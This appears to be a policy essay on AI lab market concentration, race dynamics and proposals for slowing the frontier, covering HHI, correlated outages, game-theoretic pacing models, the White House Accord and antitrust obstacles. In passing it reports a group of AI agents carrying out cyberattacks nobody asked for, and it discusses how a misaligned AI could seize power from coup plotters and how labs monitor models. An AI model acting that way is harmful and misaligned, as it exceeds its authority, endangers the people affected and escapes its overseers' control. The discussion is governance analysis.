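Distant followers count here too, because customers can buy from them. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A market of n equal firms scores 10,000/n, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, while three equal firms would score 3,333 and two would score 5,000. A high score does not prove that firms can overcharge, since they may have won their customers by being better. Still, a policy that drove out the many low-priced followers could raise prices more than a merger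 of two contenders would.

The effect on wages is less simple. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $10 when an AI does. A monopolist can charge just under $100 and keep nearly all the savings. Competition among labs pushes the price towards $10, which passes the savings to customers but leaves the worker competing with a $10 service. More labs would therefore spread the gains from automation more widely without saving that worker's job.

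*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which market power becomes political power. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to beat foreign competitors. The companies absorb much of the economy and become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to essential AI, the equivalent of a national strike.

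That threat works only if customers can't buy elsewhere. If there are nine sellers, all nine must refuse to serve the target, which is unlikely unless one government can give orders to all of them. Other parts of Carvalho's worst case don't depend on the number of sellers. For example, elites might abandon public education and democratic institutions once they no longer needed other people's work, even if many companies sold the AI that replaced it.

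### One failure that hits everyone

If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one AI system, a single flaw can disable all of them. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance per year of a failure that takes down its system for all its customers.

| Equal suppliers | Some customers lose service | All customers lose service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |

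In every row, an average of 5 percent of customers lose service each year. Having more suppliers helps only because one outage that hits everyone does more harm than smaller outages that together hit as many customers. When one hospital's system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but they can't if all the systems fail together.

The table assumes that failures are independent, but the tests of language models described earlier suggest they would not be. Different labs also depend on the same suppliers. According to Akimitsu, a single firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging (the assembly of processors and memory into one unit) that current AI chips require. Adding a tenth lab would not protect against a fire or blockade that stopped that firm's work.

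Akimitsu adds that such inputs are a small share of the final cost, so the main danger is losing them altogether rather than paying more for them. Antitrust authorities can do little about this, because many critical suppliers are foreign. Many weak labs that share one chip supplier may therefore be as exposed as a few strong ones. The supplier could also decide who competes by favouring some labs over others.

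### Loss of outside scrutiny

When there are three labs, each has two rivals that can look for faults in its systems. If two of them merge, each remaining lab has only one rival, and a monopoly has none. Researchers who object to a lab's conduct can also move to a competitor, but under a monopoly they would have to leave the field or the country.

The usual reply is that a government can supervise a few labs more closely. A regulator with 30 qualified auditors could assign ten to each lab if there were three labs, but only three to each if there were ten. This is an advantage while qualified auditors are scarce, and independent auditors could replace some of the scrutiny that rival labs provide.

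Closer contact may also make the regulator less independent. A government has limited attention (there is only one president, for example), so it would probably work more closely with each lab if there were fewer of them. If it relied on a single lab for its weapons and intelligence analysis, it would find it hard to shut that lab down. Akimitsu, reviewing research on concentrated markets, notes that a company with market power has both the money and the motive to seek political influence.

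### One Western project or several

Some proposals would merge all Western AGI development into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines how this would affect racing, security and power. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though this is very uncertain.

A single project would end racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also moderate the race without merging the companies. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling American chips could lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for safety, but China might merge its own labs in response.

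Under Gan's rule, quadrupling a project's chips doubles its pace. Merging the five American contenders would therefore create a project 2.24 times as fast as each had been, assuming they had equal stocks of chips. Merging four equal Chinese labs would double their pace. If both countries merged their labs, the American project would gain only 12 percent in speed relative to the Chinese one. It might lose that gain to bureaucracy, or to Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan. A merger could also make pausing harder, because the project's supporters would have justified it as a way to beat China.

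A single project would have fewer systems to protect and would probably get the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate labs did. Forethought expects the security benefit to be greater against weaker thieves than against China, which has the means to steal the project's models and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

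The main argument against the project is that it would concentrate power. One organisation would control the most capable systems, work closely with the government, and have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models to everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

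A well-designed project could limit this danger. For example, it could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with many companies that would adapt and sell them. Laws could also bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. But a powerful project might ignore such rules or get them changed, whereas a company with competitors must keep serving its customers to survive. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project that several governments would run together. Such a project would also concentrate capability, but no single government would control it.

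Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. It says its best guess could be wrong if governments can't secure several projects or regulate a race between them, if China lacks the chips to respond, or if the risk of AI takeover outweighs the risk from concentrated power. It doubts the last partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent.

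### Resilience or nonproliferation

Having more developers can also put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people. One response is nonproliferation, which means trying to limit how many people have them. Another is resilience, or trying to limit the harm those people can do, for example through better computer security.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risk. They argue that defending against superintelligence calls for central control, while defending against misuse often calls for spreading power and access more widely. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, as they expect, drastic measures to control it would worsen problems such as inequality.

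Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. For AI, that chokepoint is mostly chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium but are harder to restrict, even though one company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones.

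To illustrate brittleness with invented numbers, suppose 100 groups have access to a dangerous model, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster with it. If someone leaks the model, 10,000 groups have access.

| | No leak | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defences | 1.0% | 63% |
| Defences that stop nine in ten disasters | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Keeping the model secret with ordinary defences is safer than releasing it with strong defences only if the chance of a leak is below about 14 percent. Secrecy and strong defences together are safer than either alone. They also work well in sequence, with secrecy first, because secrecy can create the adaptation buffer Toner describes.

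Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case on November 10 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want a broad range of defences, including work on making AI behave as intended, but say that resilience is the most neglected and must become central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a policy that depends on keeping them scarce would fail.

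The case for resilience is weakest on timing. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform society over decades. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. If a dangerous capability arrives within months, slow-moving hospitals and governments may not be ready. Governments have also been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because they find it easier to justify regulating a few AI companies than society at large.

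Better hospital security would do little against a coup by people inside the leading lab. The equivalent defence against a coup is to ensure that several independent organisations have systems nearly as capable as the leading lab's. This conflicts directly with keeping such systems in few hands.

### A break-even test

The race models let us calculate how dangerous concentration would have to be to cancel the benefit of having fewer labs. In Gan's main calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with three labs and 53 percent with two.

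1. Going from three labs to two saves 22 percentage points of catastrophe risk.
2. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe. The merger then does more harm than good only if it adds more than 22 points of dictatorship risk.
3. A dictatorship can last only if no catastrophe occurs, which with two labs is 47 percent of the time. If there were no risk of dictatorship with three labs, the risk with two would have to reach 22/47, or 47 percent, in the futures without a catastrophe.

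The last column of the table gives this break-even level for several versions of the models. Figures marked "about" are estimates from Gan's formulas and published results.

| | Catastrophe risk, three labs | Catastrophe risk, two labs | Dictatorship risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, main calibration | 75% | 53% | 47% |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | 75% | about 55% | about 44% |
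| Gan, lower-risk calibration | 25% | about 15% | about 12% |
| Polborn, α = 3 | 6.1% | 6.7% | no gain to cancel |
| Polborn, α = 30 | 39.2% | 41.7% | no gain to cancel |

In the lower-risk calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent when three labs race. The merger then lowers that chance by only about 10 percentage points, so a much smaller danger of dictatorship is enough to outweigh the benefit. This helps explain Forethought's position. If the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is already below 10 percent, no merger can lower it by as much as 10 points.

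In the coup example with strong rivals, going from three labs to two adds 2.5 points of risk, well below 12. With weak rivals, the merger reduces the risk of a coup. By these numbers, the merger passes the test in all three of Gan's versions, but the probabilities of a coup attempt and of a rival stopping it are made up.

In Polborn's model, the merger raises the risk of catastrophe even without counting the dangers of concentration. (Both rows use Polborn's formula for small changes and assume a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.) The merger could be worthwhile only if it made a seizure of power less likely. Disagreement about how labs respond to an extra rival therefore matters more here than modest differences in the estimated risk of a coup.

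The break-even levels also depend heavily on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad. If a dictatorship were half as bad as the catastrophe, the levels would double, to 94 percent in Gan's main calibration and about 24 percent in the lower-risk one. Someone who thinks a dictatorship, unlike extinction, could eventually end would accept more concentration for the same reduction in catastrophe risk.

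The test also counts the two dangers separately, although one can cause the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI with power and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned AI could then seize power for itself. If the commenter is right, a merger that made coups more likely would also reduce catastrophe risk by less than the table indicates.

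Gan's comparison removes the third lab and its chips, but a real merger would keep the chips. By Gan's formula, a merged lab with twice the chips would advance about 41 percent faster if it put the same share of them into capability research. Its larger lead might let it slow down, but comparing two equal labs with three does not show whether it would.

The test leaves out higher prices, lost scrutiny and shared failures as well. These might be minor next to a catastrophe, but they are more certain, and some would begin as soon as the labs merged. The test also leaves out foreign rivals. Gan finds a 6 percent risk with one lab, which would make a monopoly look much safer than three labs. A single Western project would not lower the risk that far while a Chinese contender remained, but it would still bring many of the dangers of a monopoly at home.

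## Slowing the race without reducing the number of labs

Governments or labs could also keep every contender in the race and slow them all with a common rule, such as a speed limit or a required precaution. This avoids many of the dangers of concentrated power, because the number of owners doesn't fall. It also weakens a lab's usual reason for hurrying, because its rivals slow down too. But the number of contenders (n) still matters, because each one has to keep to the rule.

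### Why larger groups find it harder to cooperate

Economists study the same problem in price agreements. Suppose n equal firms share a market that earns 1 per period when they all charge a high price.

1. Each firm that keeps to the agreement earns 1/n per period. If a dollar next period is worth δ today, this income is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market once and earns about 1. A price war follows, and nobody earns anything after that.
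3. The agreement holds if (1/n)/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

Two firms therefore need a patience (δ) of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and nine need 0.89.

Real firms could usually meet this condition. If rivals notice a price cut within a month and interest is 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.99, which is high enough for more than 100 firms. Any chance that the game will end before the others can respond lowers δ and makes the condition harder to meet. An AI race could end that way if a lab cheated and won. By the formula, an agreement between two labs could hold with up to a 50 percent chance of such an ending, but an agreement among nine labs could hold with only up to an 11 percent chance.

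An agreement on speed also differs from one on prices. A price cut stops helping the cheater once rivals match it, while a lab that breaks a speed limit may keep its lead. If the other labs respond by racing, they endanger themselves as well as the cheater. But breaking a speed limit can be dangerous for the lab that does it, and a government can make the limit law.

Experiments suggest that cooperation fails in much smaller groups than the formula implies. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had groups of two to five participants act as firms and repeatedly choose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes cooperated by holding back output. Groups of three produced about as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts, and groups of four or five never cooperated. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr reviewed such experiments in 2018, added two of their own, and found that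 cooperation falls when the number of firms rises from two to three and again from three to four.

AI labs, however, can talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared pricing experiments with and without communication, in groups of up to eight. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, most of all in medium-sized ones. Nine labs that meet regularly may therefore cooperate better than four that never speak, though the participants in these experiments were not risking a lasting lead.

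### When two firms hold each other back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines whether two firms would slow down without outside enforcement. A firm races when it goes at full speed and paces when it stays level with safety knowledge, which advances at the slower speed g.

In one example, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 22 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and any capability beyond the level safety has reached carries the same danger per year.

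1. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by about 10 percent a year. If both pace, it grows by about 5 percent. Racing together is therefore better for them when the danger is below 5 percent a year, and in that case no agreement to pace lasts.
2. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races whatever happens. Pacing until the rival catches up slows the leader's profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year, but it avoids the danger for that time. If the danger is above 10 percent a year, the leader gains by pacing even against this rival.
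3. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

In general, the two cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Faster safety research lowers both. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, pacing would become possible at a danger of 2.5 percent a year instead of 5.

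The table applies the formulas to this example, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year. The third column covers the case where a firm can hide its progress for a fixed time. The last column gives the longest pause that firms already ahead of safety would accept while safety catches up.

| Danger per year | If progress is visible | Longest hiding time at which pacing survives | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
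| Below 5% | race | none | none |
| 6% | race or pace | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 8% | race or pace | 8.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 12% | pace | any | 3.9 years |

These delays would probably be shorter for AI. If profits, interest and danger all moved ten times as fast, the delays would be a tenth as long, so 2.1 years would become less than three months. The last column also implies that firms can wait too long to start pacing. Once they are far enough ahead of safety, they would lose more from the pause they need than they would gain.

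If firms hide their progress for any length of time, racing is an equilibrium no matter how great the danger. When two equally advanced firms expect each other to race, neither can reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because the other still advances the frontier.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model a third firm. Their pacing equilibrium also requires the leader to wait while the follower races to catch up. Industry leaders are unlikely to volunteer for such a rule, but a rule that preserved their lead would give followers less reason to sign.

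### One lab's restraint and a rule for all

In Gan's calibration, if three racing labs all follow the common rule that is best for them as a group, the race lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

A lab that slows to the same pace on its own achieves much less. The table gives estimates from Gan's formulas for cases in which only some labs slow down.

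| Labs at the slow pace | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One of three | about 56% |
| Two of three | about 18% |
| All three | 6% |

When one lab slows down, the other two are still racing each other, so they slow down only slightly. The slower lab's chance of winning falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. When two labs slow down, the third has such a safe lead that it takes about 35 months instead of 18. This depends on the third lab knowing its lead is safe.

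Even a mild common rule lowers the risk more than drastic restraint by one lab. With delays capped at a year, the best common rule still cuts the risk to 47 percent.

Without enforcement, labs would not keep a promise to stay at the slow pace, according to Gan. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, far below a competing lab's hurdle of 8.3, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

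The rule also has to cover speed. Suppose every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, but could still choose its own pace. The labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, taking the extra power from customers, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

In his September 2026 call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

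- every leading lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's
- labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. This could make a later speed limit easier to enforce, though it does not itself slow Anthropic down. Evaluators inside a lab can see models before release, so the lab can't hide its progress for as long. They can also confirm that the lab is complying without revealing its methods to rivals. Nine labs would need nine teams of evaluators. If the labs had to watch each other instead, there would be 36 pairs to monitor.

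Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea of pacing. But supporting pacing doesn't commit a lab to any particular speed. The critic Dave Karpf objects that the industry should not regulate itself, and points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. A limit that froze the labs' positions would suit Anthropic, although that doesn't make the limit unsafe.

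In the White House Accord, the five American contenders and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

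The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, though its audits could lower the risk in other ways.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time, and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

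Amodei turned to legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first voluntary steps towards the whole framework.

| Measure | Who has committed to it | Does it limit speed? |
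|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | no |
| Agreement among labs in democracies | nobody yet | yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | would bind labs if Congress passed it | yes |
| White House Accord | six companies, voluntarily | no |

Limiting the speed of AI development also requires a way to measure it. Mowshowitz (2026) begins *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what pacing means and what concrete steps it requires. Gan's rule limits the share of computing power that goes into capability research. Inspectors could check that share, but better algorithms would let a lab advance faster without exceeding it. A limit based on test results would account for progress from better algorithms, but a lab could hide what its models can do.

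### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to raise prices or limit output. If labs agree to delay the release of better models, customers could argue that they are limiting output. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

Within days of his essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The lawsuit shows the legal risk of appearing to have such an agreement, though it doesn't show that the companies had one.

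Safety concerns may not be a defence under antitrust law for labs that agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept a defence that treated competition itself as unreasonable. Labs that claim a race is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Agreeing on tests or sharing information about accidents is legally safer, because the labs can still compete on speed and price.

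AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reports the request in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

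The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to several contributors. One position it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. Another possibility is clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies, which would reduce uncertainty but would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

In Fonseca and Normann's experiments, groups kept colluding successfully after they could no longer talk. Labs that met to discuss speed might likewise learn to avoid competing on price, which is a reason to keep any exemption narrow. It could cover only the speed limit, require a government official at every meeting, and ban discussion of prices, customers or wages.

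A law that set the speed limit directly would avoid most of the problem. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, and each lab would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with its rivals. A law would also bind labs that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and could penalise any that cheated.

### Labs outside the agreement

An American law would not bind the four Chinese contenders, which could overtake the American labs if enough of their progress is homegrown.

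Suppose again that a follower is six months behind and that it gains less from leakage as the lead shrinks. Let s be the leaders' new speed and h the follower's homegrown speed, both as fractions of the leaders' old speed. The lead then moves towards

6 × (s − h)/(1 − h) months.

If the leaders keep progressing faster than the follower could with only its own research, the follower never catches up. The table shows how long catching up takes in other cases.

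| Leaders' new speed | All progress homegrown | Half homegrown | A quarter homegrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 months | never | never |
| 50% | 12 months | never | never |
| 25% | 8 months | 13 months | never |
| Full pause | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |

Leakage keeps followers close, but copying alone can't put them ahead, because they have nothing left to copy once they catch up. An outsider overtakes the leaders only if its own research is faster than their reduced pace, and stolen research methods could speed up its research enough to do so.

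The extra time that Amodei wants may therefore be possible without China, but not in every case. If critical capabilities are a year away at full speed, halving the pace would delay them by another year. A fully independent follower would catch up after the first year, but one that got half its progress from leakage would still be almost a month behind at the end of the second.

An outsider that took the lead would also undermine the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so the other labs' restraint would no longer reduce it. The agreement could include a clause relaxing its limits if an outsider came within, say, two months of the leaders. But that clause would restart the race just when the rivals were closest, and labs might exaggerate an outsider's progress to escape the limits.

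Including the Chinese labs would remove the need for such a clause, but it would require the two governments to cooperate. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused to cooperate, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei nevertheless credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let the two governments warn each other after an accident, but it wouldn't limit anyone's speed.
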